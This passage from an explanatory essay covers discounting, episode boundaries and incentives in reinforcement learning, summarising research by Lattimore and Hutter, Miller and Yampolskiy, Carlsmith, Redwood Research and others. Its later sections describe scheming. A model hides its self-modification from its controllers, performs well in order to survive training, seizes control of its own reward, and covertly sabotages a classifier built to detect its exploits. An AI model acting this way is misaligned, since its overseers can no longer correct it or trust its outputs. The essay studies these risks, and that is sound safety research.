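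Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated agent as a game with one player per step, each with its own weights. They prove that the game always has an equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the example with the growing reward, the agent that looks two steps ahead waits if it expects its next self to collect, and collects if it expects its next self to wait. This gives two equilibria, one that collects at odd steps and one that collects at even steps. The agent gets 1/2 under one and 2/3 under the other, but its selves still have to agree on which to play. Lattimore and Hutter consider this need to coordinate another reason to use consistent discounting.

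### Would a capable agent rewrite its later self?

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper's agent weights a reward delayed by t days by 1/(1+t). On Tuesday it must choose between a reward of 16 at once and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

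Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational AGI could easily be time-inconsistent, changing its mind merely because time has passed. In economics, a rational agent has a complete and transitive ranking of its options and picks the best one, which doesn't require time-consistency. Most ways of discounting are time-inconsistent, so they think an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would "almost certainly" be too. An AGI that took its preferences from people could also inherit their inconsistency.

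An agent normally has reason to protect its utility function, because it would pursue its present goals less well with a different one. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an exception arises when a change would improve how other agents behave, and that a time-inconsistent AGI would regard its later selves as other agents. It could restrict a later self's options, or even reduce that self's intelligence or information so that it defers to the plan of a predecessor that could think better.

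The AGI could also rewrite its discount function as 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the rewrite. If it does this on Monday, on Tuesday it values the 16 available that day at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 available on Wednesday at 30/3 = 10, so it waits for the 30. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition because the agent gives each day's reward the same weight on Tuesday as it did on Monday.

The rewritten agent still doesn't discount exponentially. Delaying a reward by one day halves its value if the reward was due on the day of the rewrite, but lowers it by only 1% if the reward was due 99 days later. Two identical agents that rewrite themselves on different days can therefore disagree later about the same choice.

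The argument depends on several assumptions about the agent, the first being that it discounts inconsistently. Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, but this is weak evidence that the agent's is, because training doesn't pick one at random, and an agent's learned aims may involve no discounting by delay at all. Miller and Yampolskiy also note that an agent which can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. On Tuesday, such an agent would choose the 30 and borrow against it unless the interest for one day was above 87.5%. A reversal would then have to involve something the agent can't trade.

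The agent must also foresee the reversal, which requires a correct model of how its own weighting of rewards will change, not just good predictions of the outside world. A naive agent sees no reason to bind or rewrite its later self, because it expects that self to agree with it.

Finally, the agent must be able to make a lasting change. If the hyperbolic agent locks in the 110, on day 30 it still prefers the 100 and would give up as much as 8.3 to undo the lock. Rewriting its weighting removes that motive, but the agent needs access to whatever determines the weighting. In a neural network, this may not be a formula that anyone can find and edit.

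Miller and Yampolskiy themselves list six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself, at least at first:

- Its creators may have made the change impossible.
- It may not want to make the change, for example because it dislikes altering itself.
- It may have other ways to bind its later self.
- It may not want people to discover that it can modify itself while they still control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do.
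- It may lack a reliable clock. Under relativity, elapsed time depends on speed and gravity, so a later self could alter m by travelling very fast.

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that a rational agent can't, by definition, find its later self's different choice acceptable. This only shows that the agent would prefer its present plan to be carried out, other things equal. Whether it acts on that preference depends on whether it has the means and what it would have to give up. An agent therefore has a reason to change its own weighting early if it discounts inconsistently, knows it does, and can make the change without giving up much. Miller and Yampolskiy present no experiment. They advise programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one.

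### Hyperbolic discounting from many exponentials

An average over agents that each have a fixed γ can discount hyperbolically, even though each of them is time-consistent. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, use this to train a hyperbolic agent with ordinary methods. For k = 1, averaging γᵗ over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives 1/(1+t). For any positive k, the calculation is

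∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ = [γᵏᵗ⁺¹/(kt+1)]₀¹ = 1/(1+kt).

Since γᵏᵗ = (γᵏ)ᵗ and γᵏ is also between 0 and 1, this is an average of exponential discount functions. The average falls less steeply at long delays because the functions with smaller γ shrink toward zero faster and contribute less. If we average only the functions with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the weight falls by 30% over the first step. Between delays of ten and eleven steps it falls by only 10%, because almost all the remaining weight comes from γ = 0.9.

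Fedus and colleagues also draw on an interpretation that Peter Sozou proposed in 1998, which extends the reading of γ as the chance of surviving each step. With a constant hazard rate λ, that chance is γ = e^(−λ), and the agent survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If it doesn't know λ and gives each value the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k, its expected chance of survival is

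∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

An unknown hazard can justify the hyperbolic weights on day 0, but not the change of mind on day 30. An agent still alive on day 30 has evidence that the hazard is low. With k = 0.2, Bayes' rule lowers its average estimate from 0.2 a day to 0.2/7, or about 0.03. Its chance of surviving another day is then 7/7.2, so it values the 110 at about 107 and waits. To prefer the 100, it would have to ignore its own survival or believe that it now faced a new, unknown hazard. An agent that learns from its survival ends up with weights of the same form as those of Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten agent, without rewriting anything.

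Fedus and colleagues built their agent by estimating values for a limited set of discount factors and combining them in a weighted sum. They first tested it in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path 1 takes 1 step and gives a reward of 1, path 2 takes 4 steps and gives a reward of 2, path 3 takes 9 steps and gives a reward of 3, and so on. Each test episode has an unknown hazard rate drawn from Sozou's distribution with k = 0.05.

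The true expected value of path 10 is 10/6, or about 1.67. An agent with γ = 0.975 picked the best path but valued path 10 at only about 0.80. Over all paths, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic values and 0.566 for γ = 0.975, the best single discount factor tested. The hyperbolic values were this much more accurate only when the assumptions about the hazard were good. With k set to half its true value, their error was 0.814, higher than the error for γ = 0.975. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic values and 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

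In Pathworld the agent makes only one decision, so it can't change its mind. Atari games require many decisions, and there the hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 games. But another version, which learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one, did nearly as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from learning over several horizons at once rather than from acting on hyperbolically discounted values. Learning over several horizons seems to help the network represent the game.

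Brains may also learn over several horizons at once. Fedus and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Kurth-Nelson and Redish in which many small learners, each with its own γ, together approximate hyperbolic choices. They describe the model as consistent with brain-imaging studies. It suggests how animals could discount non-exponentially, but their choices would also depend on how the brain combines the learners' values. The Atari agent that learned many horizons but acted on one shows that this step matters.

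### Training when the Bellman recursion fails

Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent starts over with the same weights at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the agent's objective therefore "resets at every time step", so its policy may not be optimal for any single objective fixed at the start.

The Bellman recursion calculates the value of the present state from the value of the next one. In *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, Ko and Huh (2026) identify the property this requires and call it multiplicativity. The discount from now to a later date must equal the discount from now to any date in between, times the discount from that date to the later one. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2, a two-day delay has a weight of 1/1.4, or 0.714, but two one-day delays multiply to 0.694. The value that tomorrow's agent calculates is therefore not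 the one that today's agent needs. Under mild conditions, exponential discounting is the only multiplicative rule that depends on delay alone.

Moghimi and colleagues restore the recursion by precommitment. They keep the weights d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on from the start of the episode, and let the discount factor change from step to step:

Qₜ(s,a) = R(s,a) + (dₜ₊₁/dₜ) × expected maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(s′,a′).

Here Qₜ(s,a) is the value of action a in state s at step t. With k = 1, the factor is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth, so the policy has to account for elapsed time. In a task without an end, the factor approaches 1, which removes the contraction that makes values converge, so Moghimi and colleagues cap it below 1.

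For Atari, the agent also learns values for several discount factors, but it changes how much each one counts. After t steps, it multiplies the weight of each γ by γᵗ and rescales the weights, so the values for larger γ gradually count for more. In a comparison on 50 games, with three runs per game, this time-consistent agent did better on 39 than a time-inconsistent version with the same hyperbolic discount. The mean improvement was about 40% and the median about 18%. It kept a considerable advantage when the inconsistent agent could also see how much time had passed. But Atari scores don't discount late points, so an agent that becomes more patient during a game may score better partly for that reason.

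Ko and Huh avoid the recursion. Their method first trains a rough policy by simulating whole runs and adjusting the policy to raise the total discounted reward. To choose an action, it then simulates many runs from the current state, discounts their rewards from that moment, and calculates how much a small change in the state would change the total. It picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. When the discounting isn't multiplicative, the method is meant to find the equilibrium policy of a sophisticated agent.

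The method was tested on problems with known reference solutions. In a consumption and investment problem with hyperbolic discounting, its average error in consumption was about 0.003, compared with 0.064 for the best competing method and 0.47 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also had the smallest errors when k varied over time. But it needs a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, through which it can calculate derivatives. PPO doesn't need one, so it had less information in this comparison.

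In the original problem, Moghimi and colleagues' precommitting agent would wait for the 110, while Ko and Huh's equilibrium agent would take the 100 if it had no lock. A designer who chooses hyperbolic discounting therefore still has to decide whether to follow the agent's preferences on day 0 or on day 30.

### Combining objectives with different discount factors

The same problem can arise without hyperbolic discounting, when an agent serves two objectives with different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted values.

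| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot in general combine objectives whose discount factors may differ under the following requirements. The objectives and their combination must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency. The combination must also rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and every objective must have some influence on it.

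The axioms require the combined value to be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with fixed weights. One step earlier, the future contributes w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. The agent ranks plans the same way at both times only if this equals γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) for some γ. If V₁ and V₂ can vary independently, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ.

The theorem does not apply if the agent's weights can depend on its history. The agent can multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective, and including that number in the state makes the reward Markovian again. Moghimi and colleagues reweight their discount factors in the same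 way.

This makes the agent consistent, but the more patient objective's relative weight grows over time. Suppose a household robot serves two people with equal initial weights, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. After ten steps, the patient person's wishes count about 357 times as much as the other's. Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency lets preferences at the first step decide everything afterwards, and doubts that later generations should have to follow their ancestors' preferences.

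Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the weights drift back towards their current starting values at a rate set by η. The agent keeps to its first-step preferences forever if η = 1 and starts afresh at each step if η = 0. Pitis tests this on an agent whose preference shifts over ten steps from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps. With η = 0, the agent plays for five steps before it settles into the new pattern. Judged by its first-step preferences, this plan has a value of 2.635. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. That plan has a value of 3.198, almost the full 3.200 of playing once and then working forever.

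## How do episodes limit what an agent is trained to care about?

Rewards that come after an episode ends don't count at all towards the return for actions in that episode, whereas discounting only reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a robot vacuum is rewarded for collecting dust and trains in episodes of 50 steps with γ = 1. Near the end of an episode, it could drive to its dock and start the next one with a full battery. But driving to the dock collects no dust, and the return for that move includes only rewards up to step 50. The robot gets no credit for charging, however much it helps, because the dust it later collects with the full battery counts towards its moves in the next episode.

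In most simulators, the episode boundary makes no difference because the reset restores everything, including the agent's battery. The boundary matters when an action affects later episodes but the resulting rewards aren't credited to it. This can happen with real batteries, shared files and human users, which don't reset between episodes.

### Endings and time limits

A training run can end because a walking robot has fallen over and can't earn any more reward, or because the designer cuts it off after a fixed number of steps to start again somewhere else. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show that agents learn the wrong values when the algorithm treats these two endings as the same.

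Many algorithms move the estimated value of a state towards a target after each step. After a real ending the target is just the reward r. Otherwise it is

r + γ × v(next state),

where v is the agent's current estimate. Using an estimate inside the target in this way is known as bootstrapping. At a time limit, the right target depends on the task. If the task really lasts 200 steps, the target is r, and the agent needs to see how much time remains. If the task goes on indefinitely and the limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping.

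Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step of steady walking and γ is 0.99, so walking forever is worth 100. The designer stops each run after 200 steps and treats the stop as a terminal state, with no future reward. The robot has no clock, so it can't tell the last step from the others, and one step in every 200 seems to lead to no further reward. Its estimate v of the value of walking settles where v = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × v, which gives about 67. It would have learned about the same value with γ = 0.985 and no time limit. The time limit has therefore shortened the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 67, although γ is still set to 0.99.

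Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a small grid with goals in two opposite corners, with rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and every episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99.

| How the algorithm treats the time limit | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with no clock | Head for the nearest goal, even if it can't get there in time |
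| As an ending, with a clock | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Not as an ending | Always head for the corner that pays 50 |

Short training runs don't guarantee a short horizon. The last agent learned to make journeys longer than any run it had experienced, because its runs started in different places and bootstrapping combined the values learned from many of them.

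The same was true of a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. When it could see the clock and runs ended after 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance, but it would have fallen if the run had continued. With bootstrapping at the time limit, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

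An agent that knows how much time is left may also take more risks near the end. In another of the paper's tasks, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit before time runs out. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking straight away. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't tell these two situations apart.

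Discounting can hide such problems. On several of 19 standard control tasks, PPO performed better when the remaining time was added to the agent's input. Without discounting (γ = 1), the version without this input often failed badly because the returns it had to average varied much more.

### When rewards after a reset count

When a robot falls, the designer can put it back on its feet and keep counting its rewards instead of ending the task. Wan and colleagues compared these two objectives on five simulated robots, using four algorithms. In the continuing version, a robot that fell or flipped lost 10 points and returned to its starting position, and all later rewards still counted. In the episodic version, the agent maximized reward only up to the reset. The researchers then ran both kinds of policy for 10,000 steps in the continuing task.

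The policies from continuing training earned a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons, usually while falling more often. The contrast was extreme for the humanoid robot trained with soft actor-critic.

| Training objective | Reward per step | Falls in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward up to the reset | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| All rewards, including those after resets | 8.01 | 163.5 |

The first robot loses all the reward it could still have collected in the episode when it falls, while the second loses only 10 points and a little time, so it can still do well by running recklessly. The two robots are in the same simulator and differ only in what counts toward the objective after a fall.

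The second robot may not have needed to be so reckless. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 point to 100, the humanoid's falls dropped from about 215 to about 2. Its reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed (7.64 against 7.61). The 163 falls therefore reflect what the algorithm happened to find as well as what the objective favours.

Resets also help agents learn, which makes it harder to infer an objective from the results. In five further tasks that had no resets, the researchers added random resets with a probability of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% per step. For a simulated swimmer, the best setting improved soft actor-critic's final reward rate by 1,384%, measured relative to a policy that acts at random. The improvement was 370% and 465% for two similar algorithms, but only 9% for PPO. Resets made little difference on a reaching task and a pushing task.

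Resets help partly because they free an agent that is stuck. The swimmer's problem was instead that its front joint could keep turning in one direction, so the recorded angle grew without limit and the network kept receiving values it had not been given before. Resets kept the angle near its starting value. Converting the angle to its equivalent within a single turn improved soft actor-critic's performance by 1,027% without any resets.

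In a continuing task, adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gets the same bonus per step. In an episodic task, the bonus would favour longer episodes, which affects whether an agent prefers to survive. But the algorithms Wan and colleagues tested on continuing tasks performed badly with the bonus, and in 13 of 60 combinations of task and algorithm the agent ended up worse than a random policy. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also hurt performance in most combinations. With soft actor-critic, the humanoid lost 68% of its advantage over random behaviour, although the swimmer improved greatly.

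Both failures occur because a large term common to all states hides the small differences between them, as the section on the discount factor described. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward eliminated the harm caused by the bonus but only reduced the harm caused by the higher γ.

### What counts as an episode for a language model?

For a language model, an episode could be a token, a turn, a transcript or a long-running project. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action.

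Under this definition, one transcript can contain several episodes. Suppose a model writes some code and is then asked in a second prompt to confess any shortcuts it took. If the developers score the confession separately, it is its own episode, even though it appears a few lines below the code. An episode can also span several transcripts. If ten copies of the model work on parts of one program and all receive the score of the finished program, their work forms a single episode.

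Users see sessions, which are continuous periods of interaction with the system, and rarely notice episodes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task and a session as a period bounded by the interface. A session may contain no episodes, one or several, and an episode may span several sessions if the system saves its state.

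For example, a student might use one chat from September until an exam in December, but the developers may have trained the model on single answers, each scored within seconds. No score in such training depended on an exam result, so the length of the chat doesn't show how far ahead training pushed the model to look. A developer could instead train an agent on a week-long task spread over fifty sessions, with one reward at the end. Training would then credit actions in the first session for what happened in the last.

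### The incentivized episode

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time whose outcomes training pressures the model to care about.

The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action in which outcomes can still affect the updates to the model. If training runs from January to the end of June, no update can depend on what happens in August, so the span can't exceed six months. It may be much shorter. If the training algorithm uses only outcomes from the ten minutes after each action, a model can ignore later outcomes without losing any reward.

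Carlsmith counts an outcome as part of the incentivized episode only if it has already happened when training applies the update. Suppose a manager scores an AI's decisions every evening by how much they seem likely to add to next year's profit. The incentivized episode is a day, because next year's actual profit never affects training. Yet if the manager judges well, the model that gets the highest scores may be one that tries to raise next year's profit. So a model can do well in training with goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode, even though outcomes after the episode can't influence training.

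An episode can also be longer than the designer thinks. A language model learning to predict text gets a separate score for each token, but its episodes are longer than one token. The network's calculations at one position feed into its predictions at later ones, and training adjusts the earlier calculations to improve the later predictions too. As Carlsmith points out, training therefore pushes the model to prepare for tokens beyond the next.

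Selection on top of the main training algorithm can also create incentives that extend beyond an episode. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the agent that does best in the last game. Although each game looks like an episode, the developer is more likely to keep an agent that sacrifices some reward in the early games to become stronger in the last. Researchers who try many training methods and keep the ones that work also add a weak selection pressure of this kind. Carlsmith expects most selection of this kind to have much less influence than gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the network itself.

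An action in one episode can also earn credit for its effect on other episodes running at the same time. Some algorithms for training language models score each attempt at a prompt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. Redwood Research notes that if a model found a way to sabotage the other attempts during one of them, training would reinforce the sabotage.

### An agent that plays against its past self

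*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a test for leaks of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the data it will later receive. In the test, an agent chooses at every step between cooperating and defecting, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
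| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so each action gets credit only for the reward at the same step. An agent that responds only to this credit should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because an incentive the designer meant to hide has influenced it. This environment never resets, and the intended unit of credit is a single step.

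The basic agents used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the credit they receive. Each agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting. These agents passed the test and almost never showed any sign of the hidden incentive.

Carlsmith considers an agent that can either take 1 for itself or give 10 to its successor the next day, and wonders whether receiving the 10 might strengthen the habit of giving it. For a single agent with a fixed policy and no memory, it doesn't on average, even though cooperation leads to situations in which the agent gets more reward whatever it does. Whether today's agent cooperates doesn't depend on whether yesterday's did, so receiving the 10 boosts both actions equally, and the only difference left is the extra 1 for defecting. This argument fails if something makes the agent's action correlate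 with its situation.

Population-based training trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Krueger and colleagues scored the agents on their reward at the last step before each replacement. An agent that tends to cooperate has usually cooperated on the previous step, so it often scores well. The agents often failed the test with this outer loop, even though each still learned with γ = 0. They failed more often in large populations and when replacement was frequent.

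Agents also failed when the outer loop replaced them after every step and so looked no further ahead than they did. A longer-sighted outer loop therefore can't fully explain the failure. In one example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5 and the loop copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 but the original earns −0.5, so the loop copies one defector over the other. At the step after that, both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators have the best scores again. Defection never spreads far because a defector scores well only until its own past choice lowers its reward.

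To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the copying procedure with an outer loop that increased the total reward over one or more steps. Agents cooperated only when the loop covered more than one step, as we would expect if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

Q-learning showed the other mechanism without any outer loop. With γ = 0, it estimates an action's value as the average reward the action has brought. The agent mostly repeats whichever action has the higher estimate. Therefore, when it defects, it has usually just defected and gets −0.5, and when it cooperates, it has usually just cooperated and gets 0. Whenever the estimate for defecting becomes the higher one, the agent defects several times in a row, and the estimate falls again. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time.

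But this result depended on how the agent was initialized. Krueger and colleagues gave it one artificial memory of a bad defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without that initialization, it always learned to defect. Where the agent did learn to cooperate, it kept cooperating when the runs continued for 50,000 steps, so the initialization didn't merely delay defection. Still, the need for this setup makes the result weak evidence about how often ordinary Q-learning would cooperate.

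The researchers then used a method they call context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the next agent benefits from its cooperation. In every run, this stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It also usually brought the cooperation rate under population-based training close to that of the basic agents. With ten agents and replacement after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

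Context swapping did not help in a simulated news service, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic and drove away users who disliked it. The recommender only had to predict clicks, but it could do better if its audience became more predictable. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed the users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows how an outer loop can exploit such an influence but provides little evidence about the size of the effect on real users.

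None of these agents has to care about its future self. The REINFORCE agent consists of one number and the Q-learning agent of two. Credit leaked across the episode boundary, and an agent can respond to credit without any view of the future. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving the same kind of test to language models. Their results would be harder to interpret, since a model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate because that text recommends it.

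### Do goals stop where the incentive stops?

Even if no credit passes between episodes, a model may learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose a designer rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within a ten-minute episode. The model can earn the same reward whether its goal is to collect coins in those ten minutes or to collect as many as possible over all time, in which case training does not directly favor the shorter-term goal.

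The simplest argument Carlsmith presents for the longer goal is that goals don't have time limits by default. Someone who wants to solve a mathematics problem in an exam usually still wants it solved after the exam ends. A model that learned to want solutions under a five-minute limit might likewise still want them after the five minutes are up. To confine the goal to those five minutes, training would also have to make the model indifferent to everything later, and nothing in the reward requires that.

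The model may also represent time in a way that doesn't match the episode. Carlsmith's episodes are spans of calendar time, but a model might track tokens, clicks or steps in a simulator. If it has learned to finish a job within 100 clicks, those clicks could take a minute or a month. If a user goes away for a week between two messages, the model may not register the gap. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely.

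Goals might also change when a model thinks about them. Training could leave it with various habits and inclinations that all favour coins, and the model might later decide that it really wants coins over all time. Some people come to care about the distant future by reflecting on ethics, although evolution never selected for outcomes a trillion years away. Carlsmith is wary of relying on this comparison because many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still care mostly about the near term.

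Training gives no direct support to goals that extend beyond the episode, and it can act against them. If a model wants a problem to be solved someday and spends its five-minute episode writing an appeal to future mathematicians, it gets no reward, and training makes this behaviour less likely. Even a model that doesn't give up reward for such a goal may waste effort on considerations that never affect its score.

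Designers can increase this pressure by offering trades between current and future reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an environment with a button that gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Pressing it is best for the current episode, so training can penalize any agent that holds back for the sake of the next one. But the paper also warns that training on short-term reward doesn't guarantee short-term thinking, because an agent may learn to press the button and still care about later episodes.

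How well training can give a model a short-term goal depends on what the model understands. A model without situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is a model in training, has no reason to hide a long-term goal. Designers can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it against waiting. A model that understands its situation might take the coins now because it has a long-term goal and wants to keep training from changing it. Taking the coins now is then no longer clear evidence of a short-term goal.

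A more troubling possibility is that training lengthens a goal because the longer goal makes the model perform better. For example, a model might be curious about things within the episode, and its curiosity might reduce its reward. If its curiosity extended over years, it might decide to score well now in order to survive training and explore later, which would raise its reward. But gradient descent makes tiny changes, and each has to improve the reward. Making the model care about next week as well as today may bring no benefit if the model still can't avoid being modified within a week. Carlsmith compares this to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting their brain. He doesn't rule it out, because networks have so many parameters that intuitions about which paths training can take are unreliable.

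Longer episodes don't remove the basic argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith notes that a month-long episode gives a model no more direct reason to care about the year five trillion than a five-minute one does. He still suspects that longer episodes make such goals more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and valuing distant consequences, though he finds part of this intuition hard to justify.

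He has a more definite worry about the manager who rewards decisions today for their likely effect on next year's profit. This training deliberately aims at a goal beyond the episode, but the manager has to judge a plan before seeing its results and may not notice that it would also harm other people. A reward given after the results were known could take that harm into account. If several long-term goals look alike to the manager, training may instil the wrong one.

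### Reward now, or reward in every episode?

A model might also come to want reward itself, and then the question is which reward. Redwood Research describes a range of possible aims:

- **Return on the action.** The model wants high credit for its present action and has no concern for its other actions.
- **Reward on the episode.** The model wants the whole episode to score well.
- **Influence in deployment.** The model wants to be the version that developers select and use, even if it has to give up reward.

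The first two produce the same behaviour in training when an episode has a single undiscounted reward at the end, as is usual for language models, because every action's return is then the episode's reward. Their behaviour can differ when actions within an episode receive different credit. PPO, for instance, limits how far one update can change an action's probability. Once an action reaches that limit, a higher return doesn't reinforce it further, and some actions in an episode can reach the limit while others don't.

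Outside training, the differences could be large. Redwood Research imagines an "honest test" in which developers give a model control over its own reward in an isolated system and truthfully tell it so. A model that wants reward on the episode should set the reward to its maximum, even if the developers then refuse to deploy it, while a model that wants influence should decline because accepting would end its chances of gaining influence. The test would work only if the model believed the developers, and it may have good reasons not to.

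The length of the episode would also matter a great deal. A model that expects its reward after one short task has little time to do anything drastic to get it. If it regards its entire deployment as one episode, seizing control of the reward could become practical, even though its goal is limited to the episode.

A reward-seeking model could care about reward beyond the current episode if it wants high reward for every copy of itself, including copies in later episodes. Whether it does may depend on what it considers itself to be. Text about AI systems usually refers to the model by name rather than to individual conversations, and developers often train a consistent character across all conversations. A model that starts reinforcement learning with the view that it is the same entity in every conversation may count the reward of other copies as its own.

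If episodes never interact, training won't discourage a model from caring about other episodes, because doing so never lowers its reward. Training starts to discourage it when helping another episode lowers the reward in the current one. For example, a model that is rewarded for confessing to shortcuts may hide a useful trick so that developers don't remove it in future episodes, and so lose the reward for an honest confession. Copies that share a codebase but receive separate scores face a similar choice whenever one could help another by lowering its own score. The more common these tradeoffs become in training, the more pressure there will be towards caring only about the current episode.

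That pressure could also teach the model to conceal its wider aim until training ends. Narrowing the aim might take only a small change to the model, because wanting reward for this episode is similar to wanting reward for all episodes. Concealment, by contrast, requires the model to understand how training would change it and to act on that understanding consistently. The narrower goal therefore seems more likely for models that plan poorly. For models that plan well, it is much less clear which outcome is more likely, and a narrow goal might not last through a long deployment in which the model can think about its aims or pass notes to other copies.

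There is little evidence to settle any of this. Redwood Research calls its cases idealized and expects real models to have mixed motives, in which even a small long-term component could change how they act. The most suggestive observation comes from a model that researchers built to exploit flaws in its rewards. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploits, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing. The classifier would never have scored the episode the model was working in, so any benefit from the sabotage could only have come outside that episode.

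But the researchers deliberately made this model cheat, using training environments borrowed from real development, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. The model may also have sabotaged the classifier for reasons other than an interest in later reward. It might have a general habit of cheating on whatever task it receives, or it might be imitating stories about machines that resist oversight. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by varying whose reward the classifier threatens. A model that wants reward for its own copies should weaken a classifier meant for them and write a good one for an unrelated model, whereas a model that cheats habitually would probably sabotage both.

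## How does limited memory change an agent's choices over time?

An agent can collect a later reward only if it still has the information it needs then. An agent that expects to forget that information may take a smaller reward now. It will then look impatient, even if its objective gives the later reward nearly full weight.

### What the agent knows when it acts

In the five-cell corridor, the agent always knows which cell it is in. Most environments show the agent less. For example, a delivery robot's camera may give the same picture in two corridors, only one of which leads to the right office. In a partially observable environment like this, the agent receives an observation instead of the full state, and the best action may depend on things it observed long ago.

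An agent rarely has room for its whole history, so it acts on a summary, the agent state. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent updates this summary at each step:

new agent state = U(old agent state, last action, new observation).

The rule U has to drop part of the old summary, encode new information, and combine it with what remains. Agents usually learn U during training. An LSTM, for example, is a network that carries a fixed-size summary from step to step and learns how much of it to keep. A transformer instead holds recent observations in a window and can access any of them directly. A memoryless agent has only its current observation.

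### Remembering is not the same as assigning credit

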